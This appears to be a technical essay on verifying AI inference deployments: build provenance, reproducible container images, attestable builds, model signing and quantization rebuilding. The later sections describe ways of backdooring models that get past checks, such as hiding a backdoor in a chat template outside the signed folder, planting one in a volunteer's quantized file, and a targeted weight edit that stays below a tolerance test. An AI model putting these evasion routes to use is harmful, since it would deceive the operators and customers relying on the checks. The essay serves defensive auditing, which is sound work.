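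The tests in the release run had failed, so GitHub skipped the normal publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. One package had grown from 868 kilobytes to 3.2 megabytes and contained a file that wasn't on the project's own file list. Provenance doesn't record any of these warning signs. SLSA points out that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes, but that standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. An attacker could have avoided such an alert by waiting for a successful run.

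SLSA's description of the provenance as accurate is true but a little generous. According to Kurmi, the malware could write its own in-toto statements and use the stolen token to get a certificate for them. The attackers couldn't have invented the workflow identity in that certificate, because it comes from GitHub's token, but they controlled the predicate and had good reason to fill it in correctly.

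The malware was a worm that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. It stole credentials from each machine it reached and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. Snyk counts 373 malicious versions in 169 packages. Mistral (2026) reports that the worm reached its packages through a developer's device. Mistral's infected npm versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file, but version 2.4.6 of its Python package ran a credential stealer when imported on Linux. Kurmi's list of compromised packages also includes a version of guardrails-ai, a Python library for building guards. TanStack's own libraries are for web pages and would rarely be in an inference image, but an orchestrator or a guard like Harbour's might well install packages like Mistral's client or guardrails-ai.

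### Level 2 or level 3?

Kurmi, of the security firm StepSecurity, wrote that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, and Snyk said the same. But the SLSA project says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2, which does not require the platform to isolate builds from one another.

The mistake is easy to make because SLSA provenance has no field for the level. A verifier works out the level from what it knows about the builder, so a valid signature can't show that a package is at Build L3.

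Isolation is what Build L3 adds, and SLSA lists three rules that the attack broke:

- One build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- A build must not be able to leave anything behind that influences a later build.

A platform can satisfy these requirements by giving each build a fresh machine, tying each cache entry to the exact inputs that produced it, and signing the provenance in a separate place that the build's own steps can't reach. With these measures, the outsiders' code at TanStack could not have passed a poisoned cache entry to the release build. Even if hostile code had reached the release machine some other way, it could not have signed anything as the release workflow.

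SLSA is right about the label, and right that Build L3 would have blocked this route. But the argument is partly true by definition, since any platform that allows cache poisoning doesn't meet Build L3. It's less clear how easily TanStack could have used a platform that did. On GitHub, a project reaches Build L3 by calling a shared workflow that somebody else maintains, and SLSA concedes that this moves the trust to whoever controls that workflow. Moving the signing step alone wouldn't have been enough, because if the build step had still restored the poisoned cache, the separate signer would have produced provenance for a malicious package.

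Changes to defaults have fixed part of the problem. GitHub limited less trusted workflows' ability to modify shared caches in June 2026, and changed its standard checkout step to refuse outsiders' code in the most commonly exploited situations. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack dropped the risky trigger and switched off its build caches. These changes block the route used in May without requiring every project to reach Build L3.

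No SLSA level covers the mistake that let the attackers in, because SLSA explicitly excludes the configuration of workflow triggers from its scope. Yet *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Filippo, 2025) found that this trigger and a similar one were the root cause of five compromises, tied for the most common cause. The Source track wouldn't have helped much either, because the release run started from a legitimate change to the main branch and the malicious code was in the attackers' own copy of the repository, where TanStack's review rules don't apply.

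A more serious limit, according to SLSA, is that once hostile code runs inside a trusted workflow, no policy applied to the resulting provenance can undo the damage. Even at Build L3, a build can pull in a malicious package because its own script installs the latest version, in which case the attacker wouldn't need to poison a cache or steal a token.

### What this means for an inference container

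Suppose Harbour's gateway uses LiteLLM, and an engineer rebuilds its image at noon UTC on 24 March without pinning versions. The build installs a credential stealer. GitHub builds the image from the reviewed revision, Fulcio certifies the workflow, and every check on the auditor's list passes. If the auditor signs a release manifest containing that image the next day, the stealer becomes part of the audited release. The inference image installs hundreds of packages, any of which could introduce malware in the same way.

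The table applies five checks to the packages themselves.

| Check on the package | LiteLLM 1.82.7 | TanStack, 11 May | Mistral's Python client 2.4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid provenance from the expected workflow | Fails, but genuine releases probably did too | Passes | Fails, as no release run existed |
| The same, with Build L3 required | Fails, as above | Fails, along with genuine packages that use npm's built-in provenance | Fails |
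| Comparison with the project's source code | Exposes the added code | Exposes the added code | Exposes the added code |
| Digest recorded before the attack | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Three-day wait before installing new releases | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |

The two checks that take the least effort, locking digests and waiting three days before installing a release, work best. PyPI recommends a lock file that records the digest of every package, and warns that a plain list of version numbers isn't one. Waiting three days works because people noticed all these attacks within hours. It also delays urgent fixes, so update tools such as Dependabot skip the wait for security updates. Those updates need human review. Comparing a package with its source is harder, because the two rarely match byte for byte unless the build is reproducible.

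Build tools need the same care as the packages that go into the image. Trivy was only a scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline, so an inventory of the finished product could easily have left it out. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* reports that the attackers replaced 76 of Trivy's release tags and failed only with v0.35.0, which GitHub had locked against changes. A pipeline that pinned the scanner to a digest would not have picked up a replaced tag.

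Checking each dependency's provenance is still worthwhile where the project normally publishes it, because a release that suddenly lacks provenance deserves a closer look. SLSA acknowledges that few organisations can check every record for every dependency themselves, and suggests relying on a trusted verifier's summary instead. Harbour's auditor would then have to trust that verifier too.

Removing a package from its registry doesn't remove it from images that already contain it. Mistral tells users to search their lock files, container images, package caches and private mirrors for the affected versions. Harbour's auditor should keep the lock files with the release manifest and compare them with new security advisories after the audit ends, because the gateway image will still match 41c7e09a even if a package inside it is later found to be malicious.

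## Can an inference container be rebuilt bit for bit?

The provenance for Harbour's inference image records that GitHub built 8f12b4a0 from revision 3e9d51c7. The auditor can verify that the record is genuine, but has to trust that GitHub's machine did only what the record describes. SLSA's draft *Build Environment track* states that the existing Build track "assumes full trust into the Build Platform". SolarWinds' customers had to trust its build platform in the same way, and attackers planted their implant there.

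A reproducible build removes most of the need for that trust, because anyone who repeats it from the same inputs gets identical bytes. The auditor checks out revision 3e9d51c7 on a separate machine, runs the release script and compares digests. If the result is also 8f12b4a0, GitHub's machine can't have altered the build unless the auditor's machine altered it in exactly the same way. That could happen if both used the same compromised compiler, a problem that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in a 1984 lecture.

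A matching rebuild doesn't show that the inputs were safe. If Harbour's lock file pinned LiteLLM 1.82.7 and a mirror still held a copy, every rebuild of the gateway image would contain the same credential stealer. The auditor would have to rebuild the LiteLLM package from LiteLLM's source repository to find the added code.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

A Dockerfile is the script that builds a container image. Building the same Dockerfile twice usually gives different digests, because details of the machine and the time of the build end up in the files.

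| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | File dates, and dates inside compiled Python files | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a standard variable that holds one fixed date, and have the image builder rewrite file dates |
| File order | An archive that lists files in whatever order the disk returned them | Sort the files first |
| Unpinned packages | `pip install flask`, which fetches the newest version | Use a lock file with digests, and name the base image by digest |
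| Network fetches | A download address that now leads to a different file | Check each download against a recorded digest, then build with the network off |
| Logs and caches | The system's installation log, pip's download cache | Delete them in the step that creates them |
| Random values | A machine identifier, or a signature made during the build | Blank the identifier; sign after the build where possible |
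| Tools and paths | Another compiler version, or a different build directory | Run the build in a fixed environment |

Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, measured how often images from ordinary Dockerfiles can be rebuilt bit for bit. Of 2,000 GitHub repositories, 1,123 had a Dockerfile that built. Solarin built each of these twice, and only 30 (2.7%) gave the same digest both times. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 match, but 78.7% still differed. Of the differing pairs Solarin inspected, 43% had different system logs, 37% different caches or small databases, and 20% different compiled files.

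Those builds ran on the same platform with the same tools. A regulator who tries to rebuild an image a year after an audit faces a harder task, closer to the one in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026). Of 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub in 2023, only 72% still succeeded when the researchers repeated them less than two years later. Among the 1,116 images for which they had both the original and the rebuilt version, none of the rebuilt images had its original digest, and only four matched in the contents of every file.

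Pinning only a few versions doesn't ensure that a container can be rebuilt bit for bit. Solarin shows two matching builds of a small web application whose Dockerfile fixes the date, names the base image by digest and pins Flask, a web framework, to version 3.0.0. But installing Flask also installs several other packages that aren't pinned, so the same Dockerfile will probably produce a different image once one of them has a new release. Malka and colleagues found that following the usual advice explained only about 12% of the variation in how many packages changed version. Harbour's auditor should therefore rebuild the image during the audit, while every input is still available, and keep copies of the inputs.

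Neither study gives a separate rate for machine-learning containers, and a measured one is hard to find. The closest example in Solarin's study is llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running language models. Its Dockerfile starts from an NVIDIA CUDA image, upgrades every system package to the newest version, installs Python tools without specifying versions, and leaves pip's cache in the image. This is only one example, but nothing in it suggests that GPU images do better than average.

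### Debian as a yardstick

Linux distributions do far better. The Reproducible Builds project tests the 37,469 source packages in the next release of Debian. On ordinary 64-bit PC processors, 95.2% of them are reproducible and 3.4% are not, and most of the rest fail to build. The project's server at reproduce.debian.net, which monitors official package repositories (Reproducible Builds, 2026), tries to rebuild the packages that Debian actually distributes, which is closer to what a user needs. In May 2026, Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that the server's success rate was above 98%.

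Since 9 May, Debian has barred packages that fail its reproducibility check from the branch used to make its next release, according to *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026). *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first fully reproducible Debian image took twelve years of work.

Debian's rebuilders also have a .buildinfo file from each original build, which they use to recreate the build environment. Harbour's auditor has no equivalent file, and since SLSA provenance can omit dependencies, Harbour would have to supply a complete list separately.

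### What a match proves for a GPU image

The remedies in the table could make Harbour's inference image reproducible. But the release workflow compiles almost nothing, so most of the matching bytes would come from files that others compiled.

| Part | What the auditor can do | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour's own code | Rebuild it from revision 3e9d51c7 | The files come from the code that the auditor read |
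| Python wheels such as vLLM and PyTorch, if pinned | Install the same wheels again | Both images contain the same wheels |
| The same wheels, if compiled from source | Compile them with the same tools and options | The wheels come from the published source, if the compiler is honest |
| NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system | Compile it from NVIDIA's published source | The module comes from that source |
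| CUDA libraries and GPU firmware | Pin them by digest | Both images contain the same vendor files |

Compiling PyTorch or vLLM from source is much more work than installing a wheel, and their GPU code usually goes through NVIDIA's closed-source compiler. A matching rebuild therefore still requires trust in NVIDIA, though less than a pinned wheel requires in whoever compiled it.

The CUDA libraries and the firmware are a firmer limit because outsiders don't have the source. *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a FOSDEM talk by Malte Poll and Paul Meyer, explains that a software vendor can supply the reference value for a malicious binary, which will then pass hardware attestation because it matches that value. Its abstract concludes that every part of the trusted software "needs to be open source and reproducible". Phala, which hosts models on hardware-protected machines, similarly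 says that the NVIDIA driver and the model's container should be open source and reproducible. No stack that relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries and firmware can fully meet that standard.

The NVIDIA driver combines open and closed parts. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes loading a modified kernel module they had compiled and still getting a pass from NVIDIA's service for checking reference values. This is one user's account, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't rely on NVIDIA's check to identify the module and should also compare the digest of the whole machine image. According to the thread, the kernel module loads firmware onto the GPU from files in the machine image. Only NVIDIA can rebuild those files, though anyone can record their digests.

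Pinning closed files is still useful. If Harbour's auditor tested the service with one version of the CUDA libraries, a matching digest shows that a later image contains the same version, so the test results still apply on the same hardware. The digest can't reveal a backdoor that the tests didn't trigger.

### The Confer image

Confer, an AI chat service designed so that its operator can't read the conversations, has published the recipe for the machine image that runs its models. According to openinertia's *Confer Image*, a copy of the recipe's repository, the image is "minimal and fully reproducible". It contains Ubuntu 24.04, NVIDIA drivers, vLLM and a Java runtime for Confer's proxy, and runs in a confidential VM, whose memory the processor shields from the host.

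The build uses Nix and mkosi. Nix is a package manager that identifies every input to a build in advance, so two people who follow the same recipe get the same build tools. Mkosi assembles an operating-system image from a distribution's packages. The FOSDEM talk recommends using them together, with a lock file for the distribution's packages. It advises against Dockerfiles because they let a build step do almost anything.

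A Linux feature called dm-verity then ties the files to the hardware's report. It divides the disk into blocks, computes a digest of each, and combines the digests step by step into one value, the root hash. The build writes the root hash into the kernel's start-up options, which the hardware measures when the machine starts. Changing any file therefore changes both the root hash and the measurement. The image has to be reproducible to the last byte because a single different timestamp would give the auditor a different root hash, and they couldn't tell a harmless difference from an attack.

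An auditor who repeats the build and gets the published measurement knows that the image contains what the recipe specifies and that nobody added a file on Confer's build machine. The match doesn't show that Ubuntu compiled its packages honestly, because mkosi installs them already compiled. Debian's success rate doesn't apply to these packages, because Ubuntu compiles its own. The closed parts of the NVIDIA drivers also come compiled from the vendor. The project's own claim that the image is "fully reproducible" covers only how the image is assembled.

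Switching to Debian would make the distribution's packages easier to reproduce. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, adopted mkosi partly to use Debian's reproducible packages, according to its *Building Trust Through Reproducibility*. Tinfoil, which runs AI models in confidential VMs, chose Ubuntu for its GPU image because Ubuntu has broad driver support, and says the image is still byte-for-byte reproducible from pinned inputs.

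Customers are unlikely to rebuild any of these images before each conversation. Tinfoil says rebuilding is fine for an occasional audit but too slow for every connection. Instead, GitHub builds the software and publishes the expected measurements in Sigstore's log, and the customer's program checks the running machine against them. The customer is then trusting GitHub again, but anyone who doubts GitHub can repeat the build and expose a false measurement, which protects customers only if someone does it.

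### Compiling inside protected hardware

Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds for software that is too difficult or too secret to rebuild. The compilation runs inside a machine whose hardware signs a report of the build's inputs and outputs. Their prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines, and works with GitHub Actions.

1. A code change causes a control program to start a fresh enclave from a public image, whose measurements anyone can look up.
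2. A small trusted program in the enclave opens a sandbox, a restricted area for running untrusted code.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and reports the revision's identifier to the trusted program, which accepts this value only once, before any of the project's code runs.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the digest of the finished file.
5. The trusted program asks the hardware to sign the enclave's measurements, the revision and the file's digest together.
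6. The signed report goes into a transparency log, and the enclave shuts down.

The trusted program stores the input revision outside the sandbox before the build script runs, so a malicious script can't replace that record. The script can report a false digest for the output, but that digest won't match the file the user downloads.

The team built eleven pieces of software without changing their source code, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that still did not build reproducibly, among them the text editor NeoVim. Starting the enclave took 42 seconds on average. Building everything took 1 hour 34 minutes, 14% longer than on an ordinary machine, or 62% longer with a stricter sandbox. None of the eleven was GPU software, though the approach should work for it, since compiling GPU code doesn't require a GPU. However, the enclave appears to keep its files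 in memory, so building an inference image of many gigabytes could take a lot of memory.

The team also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols. They tested whether an attacker could alter the source code, the finished file or the enclave's image, or pass off a fake repository as the real one. In each case, Tamarin found an attack if the verifier skipped the relevant check and none if the verifier made it. The model assumes that the hardware and the log are trustworthy. It doesn't cover the prototype's code, so it can't rule out a bug that lets a build script escape from the sandbox.

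| | Reproducible build | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier trusts | At least one person who repeated the build, and their machine | The hardware maker and the enclave's image |
| Checking a file takes | A full rebuild, or a report from someone who did one | Checking a signed report |
| Closed-source software | Only people with the source can check it | Outsiders can check it too |
| Work for developers | Remove every cause of variation, and keep removing new ones | Usually fewer than ten changed lines in the workflow |
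| Main weakness | Nobody may bother to rebuild | An attacker may break the hardware or the sandbox |

In the prototype, Amazon both makes the hardware and runs the cloud, so the verifier still has to trust the cloud provider. Processors from AMD or Intel would separate the two roles. Enclaves can also be combined with reproducible builds. If enclaves on three makers' hardware run the same reproducible build and get the same file, the verifier needs only one of the makers to be honest. The enclave's own image should also be reproducible, because otherwise the verifier has to trust whoever built it.

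Attestable builds could partly make up for the fact that customers cannot rebuild closed GPU libraries from source. NVIDIA could let an outside reviewer read a library's source under a confidentiality agreement, then publish a hardware-signed report that the released file came from the reviewed revision. Customers would have to trust the reviewer, but they would no longer have to rely on NVIDIA's own claim about which source the file was built from.

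Malicious dependencies are as much of a problem here as for ordinary provenance, because some of the test projects downloaded packages after the trusted program had recorded the revision. Nix should help, because its recipes identify their inputs in advance. *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds* (Arni, 2025) describes what may be the first Nix build of this kind. According to Arni, full control of the build company's or the cloud provider's systems is not enough by itself to forge the evidence.

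### SLSA's draft track for build machines

SLSA's draft Build Environment track, which covers the machine a build runs on, is a less ambitious version of the same idea.

| Level | What it requires | Whom the verifier still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| BuildEnv L1 | Signed provenance for the build machine's own image, which the platform checks before using it | The build platform and the cloud beneath it |
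| BuildEnv L2 | Signed measurements of the machine at start-up, which the platform compares with reference values | The cloud provider and the platform's control software |
| BuildEnv L3 | Measurements backed by the physical hardware, in practice from a confidential VM | The hardware maker and the platform's control software |

The control software stays on the list because it checks the measurements and sends each build its instructions. Even L3 gives Harbour's auditor less than an attestable build does, because it ties a machine's measurements to a build's ID, but the hardware doesn't sign the source revision or the finished image's digest. SLSA also assumes that software installed on the build machine is trustworthy, so a compromised scanner like Trivy could do damage at any SLSA level. A separate draft, the Dependency track, covers packages as they enter a build. Its highest level requires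 that a hostile package be unable to tamper with the record of what entered the build.

The draft is unclear about how much L3 covers. One passage says L3 provides evidence of the build machine's integrity for its whole lifetime, but the requirements call only for measurements before the build starts, and the draft leaves run-time checks to a possible fourth level. SLSA's *Current activities* warns that the requirements are "subject to significant change" while the track is a draft. Harbour's auditor can therefore ask a build platform for the underlying evidence, but can't yet ask it to meet a level in a finished standard.

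## Do model signatures bind the weights that are actually served?

An auditor can rebuild a container, but repeating a training run to check a model's weights would cost far too much and almost certainly produce different ones. The auditor therefore depends on the developer's signature or on a digest recorded during the audit. Either can protect the folder Harbour's inference server reads its model from. They protect the served model only if nobody changes the files between the check and the GPU and the files in the folder are the ones somebody signed. The files often aren't the signed ones, because many people run a compressed copy that the model's developer never signed.

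### How OMS signs a model

Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer introduced the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers all of a model's files as one unit. If the developer of Harbour's model used OMS, signing and checking would work as follows.

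1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It wraps the manifest in an in-toto statement, signs the statement and saves it as a Sigstore bundle, the same layers that Harbour's provenance uses. The bundle is a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. Harbour's engineer downloads the folder and the bundle. The verifying program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature comes from the signer whom the engineer named.

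For Harbour's model, the manifest might look like this, with invented digests:

```
chat_template.jinja            f0b72d49
config.json                    8e51c0d3
tokenizer.json                 13a8f07e
weights-1-of-2.safetensors     a6604be9
weights-2-of-2.safetensors     2d9f71c5
```

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on a small IBM model. Verification passes at first, then fails after the tester deletes config.json, although the weights haven't changed. Before signing, the tester removed the folder's version-control data, which the signature would otherwise have covered. The signer decides what goes into the folder, so Harbour's auditor should read the list of signed files as well as check the signature.

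Covering the small files matters because an attacker may not need to change the weights. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) cite two recent attacks that hide a backdoor in the chat template. OMS covers a template in the signed folder. But if Harbour's engine settings point to a template stored elsewhere, the engine uses that one and the signature still verifies.

Signing each file separately would cover the same bytes, but an attacker could combine last year's tokenizer with this year's weights, and every signature would be valid. Signing the whole model as one large file would prevent that, but the developer would have to hash everything again after each small edit. With OMS, a developer who edits config.json needs a new signature but can reuse the digests of the weight files.

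OMS accepts bare keys, self-signed certificates, certificates from a company's own authority, and keyless signing through a public or private Sigstore instance. The notes to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the reference implementation, add hardware devices that hold keys. This flexibility makes adoption easier, but a user who knows only that a model was signed with OMS can tell little about how hard the signature is to forge or whether it left a public record. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing, whose public log can expose a rogue insider who releases models in the company's name, if somebody monitors the log.

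### Who signs

NVIDIA, the clearest adopter, says it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that no major model hub offered signatures earlier. It uses the same format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

Adoption elsewhere is harder to establish. HiddenLayer reported around the time of the launch that Google was working on a prototype. Sigstore designed the signing library so that Kaggle and Hugging Face, two large model hubs, could build it in and check signatures when models are uploaded. The hubs could also sign unsigned uploads, but those signatures would show only what the hub received, and an impostor's upload would get one too. It is unclear whether either hub has done this, or whether large open-weight developers sign their own releases. If Harbour's model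 came without a signature, the auditor could still compute the same list of digests and sign it, which would show which files were audited but not who made them.

### From the registry to GPU memory

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time it is used, including when it reaches a hub, when a team picks it for deployment, and when it becomes the input to another model. Between leaving the hub and producing an answer, the weights pass through several places where current tools check little.

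| Where the weights are | What can check them |
|---|---|
| On a model hub or in a storage bucket | Anyone who downloads them, if a signature exists |
| On their way to the serving machine | In KServe, nothing yet; in NVIDIA's NIM inference containers, an automatic checksum |
| On the serving machine's disk | The model-validation operator, if the cluster's engineers have set it up |
| Moving from disk into GPU memory | Research prototypes |
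| In GPU memory during serving | None of the tools above |

The checksum in NIM guards against damaged downloads. If a checksum comes from the same server as the weights, someone who controls that server can change both. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the OMS signature as a separate step, which the customer performs with other tools.

In Kubernetes, an "operator" is a program that manages other programs. Sigstore's model-validation operator adds an OMS check to any pod (a group of containers that run together) with a particular label. A start-up container checks the files on disk, and the inference server starts only if the check succeeds. Red Hat ships the operator in one of its products.

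Kliukovkin points out that the operator has no information about how KServe fetched the files and cannot require a particular digest, so it would accept last year's Harbour weights, signed by the same developer. If an engineer forgets the label, the operator does not check the weights. Kliukovkin is arguing for his own design, which builds the check into KServe's download program, but these limits follow from how the operator works. His design would require either a digest or a signature that names the model and, where possible, its version. A missing signature would also prevent the server from starting, since an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature.

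In both designs, the files can be changed after the check. They sit on a volume that every container in the pod may share, so a malicious helper container, or an engineer with permission to run commands in the pod, can replace them before the engine reads them. If only the inference container restarts after a crash, the start-up check doesn't run again, and the engine reloads whatever is on the volume. Mounting the volume read-only in the inference container helps, but other containers may still be able to write to it. The operator has a mode that keeps rechecking the files, but it is still a prototype.

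Operators can avoid part of the problem by packaging the weights as a container image. Kubernetes has had stable support for mounting such an image as a read-only volume since version 1.36. The deployment's configuration can then name the image by digest, and the container runtime fetches exactly that image. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140-gigabyte model, the first download took about 76 minutes, compared with 39 minutes from a storage bucket. Later starts on the same machine took 12 seconds, compared with 41 minutes, because the machine had kept its copy. Operators who often add replicas therefore get faster starts as well as easier verification.

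KServe has three ways of fetching weights as container images, though, and a cluster can check the image in advance with only two of them. The older modelcar method runs the image as a helper container, and the oci+native address prefix mounts it as a volume. In both cases the cluster's usual container software fetches the image, so the cluster can check its digest beforehand. With oci+fetch, which was still under review, KServe's own program fetches the image after all such checks have finished.

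### What hashing costs

Kliukovkin's figure of under 0.1% applies only to hashing during the download. When he hashed the 140-gigabyte model in a separate pass afterwards, delivery took 53% longer, about 20 extra minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. His test disk was also slow, at 125 mebibytes a second, so one processor core easily kept up. On faster storage, hashing could become the bottleneck. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. At that pace, a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes, unless the program split the files and hashed the pieces in parallel.

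Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU, which also brings the check closer to where the engine uses them. An ordinary hash function processes a file from beginning to end, leaving most of a GPU's cores idle. Sentry splits the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes the blocks in parallel, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs until one remains. The fastest version reads the weights in place in GPU memory and needs only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. It was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a CPU, with the top figure for SHA-3. With SHA-256, which modern CPUs speed up with special instructions, the best result was about 30 times as fast on the same GPU and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

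GPT2-XL was the largest model in the tests, about a sixteenth the size of Kliukovkin's, so the speeds for a large serving model are an extrapolation. Sentry also hashes the weights as arranged in memory, so the developer's OMS signature wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to sign those digests too. An engine that divides the weights among several GPUs, or merges some of them as it loads, would hold different arrangements from the ones the developer signed. Sentry also assumes that whoever runs the check is honest, so it protects Harbour from a tampered download but doesn't protect customers from Harbour.

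Spoczynski and Melara (2025), two Intel researchers, say in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that their GPU software cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, and that checking on the GPU closes the gap between checking the model and using it. They describe scaling trends without giving timings, and the rest of their case depends on the memory speeds of modern GPUs. Memory speed isn't the only limit, though. They put the connection between the main computer and the GPU at 32 gigabytes a second, so transferring 100 gigabytes would take about three seconds.

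The paper's example code doesn't bind the signature to the served weights either. It reads the model file and hashes it on the GPU, then opens the file a second time to load the weights. Someone who swapped the file between the two reads would get past the check. The code also marks the model as verified once it has computed a digest, and compares nothing unless the caller supplies signers' keys. The paper lists hardware attestation of the check as a future feature, which depends on TDX Connect, Intel's planned secure link between protected virtual machines and GPUs.

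### Quantization replaces the signed file

Suppose Harbour's operator replaces the model with a 4-bit version that a volunteer has published, in order to use cheaper machines. The developer's signature lists only the digests of the 16-bit files, so it can't show whether the volunteer compressed the weights faithfully or planted a backdoor.

Liu and Tsai studied this problem for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. They write quantization as a function:

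Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here Q is the quantized file and W is the full-precision weights. The recipe θ assigns a number format to each tensor, or block of weights. C is the importance matrix, a set of statistics from running the model on sample text. The quantizing program uses it to identify which weights need the most precision. M is the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata. E is the environment, which consists of the version of the quantizing program, the compiler and its settings, and the processor type. A signature on W fixes only one of these five inputs to Q.

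The environment matters because rounding differences can change the compressed weights. The program divides the weights into small groups and replaces each weight with a low-precision integer. Each group has a scale, and multiplying an integer by the scale gives roughly the original weight. The program tries several scales for each group and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and the group's integers may change as a result.

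The rounding difference comes from a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. Many processors can compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the product is rounded first (5.61 − 5.60) and 0.0088 if it isn't. The ARM build in the study used the combined operation by default, but the x86 build didn't.

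Liu and Tsai quantized the same file on both and got different bytes for three of four formats. The exception was an 8-bit format that doesn't search for a scale. All four matched when they switched contraction off. They measured quality on only one model, where switching it off raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. A proposal to switch contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

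### The census and the rebuilding trial

Liu and Tsai tested how often an outsider could repeat the compression. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, dropped two that held no weights, and examined one file from each of the rest. They checked whether the full-precision weights were available, whether the importance matrix was available if the publisher had used one, and whether the quantizer's version and the build environment were recorded. None of the 198 files met all four conditions.

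The count of zero is partly a result of the test's design, as the paper acknowledges. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could pass on its metadata alone. The team also searched the model cards, which are descriptions written by publishers. Nineteen named the llama.cpp version, and none named the compiler, processor type or contraction setting. By a generous count, 148 repositories lacked only the version and environment record. By a stricter count, 111 included their own full-precision weights.

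A verifier may still be able to rebuild a file with a missing record by guessing what the record contained. The team tried this on eight files from four Qwen models by one publisher, who discloses more than most, and compared the weights tensor by tensor.

| Quantized files | Model card's information only | Recipe added, x86 | Recipe added, ARM default | Recipe added, ARM with contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
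| 4-bit, three Qwen3.5 models | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8-bit, three Qwen3.5 models | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 8-bit, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4-bit, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Files that match, of 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The two missing settings were the recipe and the contraction setting. The model card lists only "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard 4-bit preset, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. A verifier can read the full recipe in the header of the published file. On x86, contraction was already off by default, so only the recipe had to be added.

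The one file that never matched came from an older llama.cpp version, which tuned its code to whatever processor compiled it. The team tried six builds, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. The two 8-bit files that failed only on ARM each differed in one all-zero tensor, which the two processors stored as different bytes with the same numerical value.

Adding the recipe also worked for all 23 compressed versions of the smallest Qwen model and for a model from IBM's Granite family. But the comparison covered only the tensors, leaving out the header because the quantizing program writes a local file path there. The GGUF header also holds the tokenizer and chat template, so a verifier has to check those separately.

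The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. The publisher had linked the sample text, so the team recomputed the matrix for the smallest model, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors. To reproduce the file, an outsider therefore needs the publisher's own copy of the matrix, with a signed digest.

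### Could the quantizer simply sign its own file?

Having the volunteer sign the 4-bit file would be simpler, but Liu and Tsai argue that this would prove only who published the file, not whether it came from the developer's weights, since a dishonest volunteer can also sign a backdoored file. They want the quantizer to sign all the inputs instead: the digest of the full-precision weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the metadata and the environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the compression and publish the results in a transparency log. The tool ggufpacker already makes the compression repeatable for files that it packages itself.

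How much of this an auditor needs depends on which file they tested. If Harbour's auditor tested the 4-bit file, its digest in the release manifest identifies the served weights, and their origin matters less. Rebuilding matters when Harbour wants to apply evidence about the 16-bit model, such as the developer's published safety tests, to a compressed copy. Even a perfect rebuild shows only that the compression was faithful, and the compressed model can still answer differently from the original.

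A verifier might instead accept a rebuild that is nearly identical, but Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could exploit this tolerance. Legitimate differences between environments are small, so a statistical test can catch random tampering once it alters roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on how many environments the verifier must allow for. At the upper end, about two million altered weights could go undetected in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A targeted attack needs to alter far fewer. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the weights for one word to make a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every change stayed below the test's threshold.

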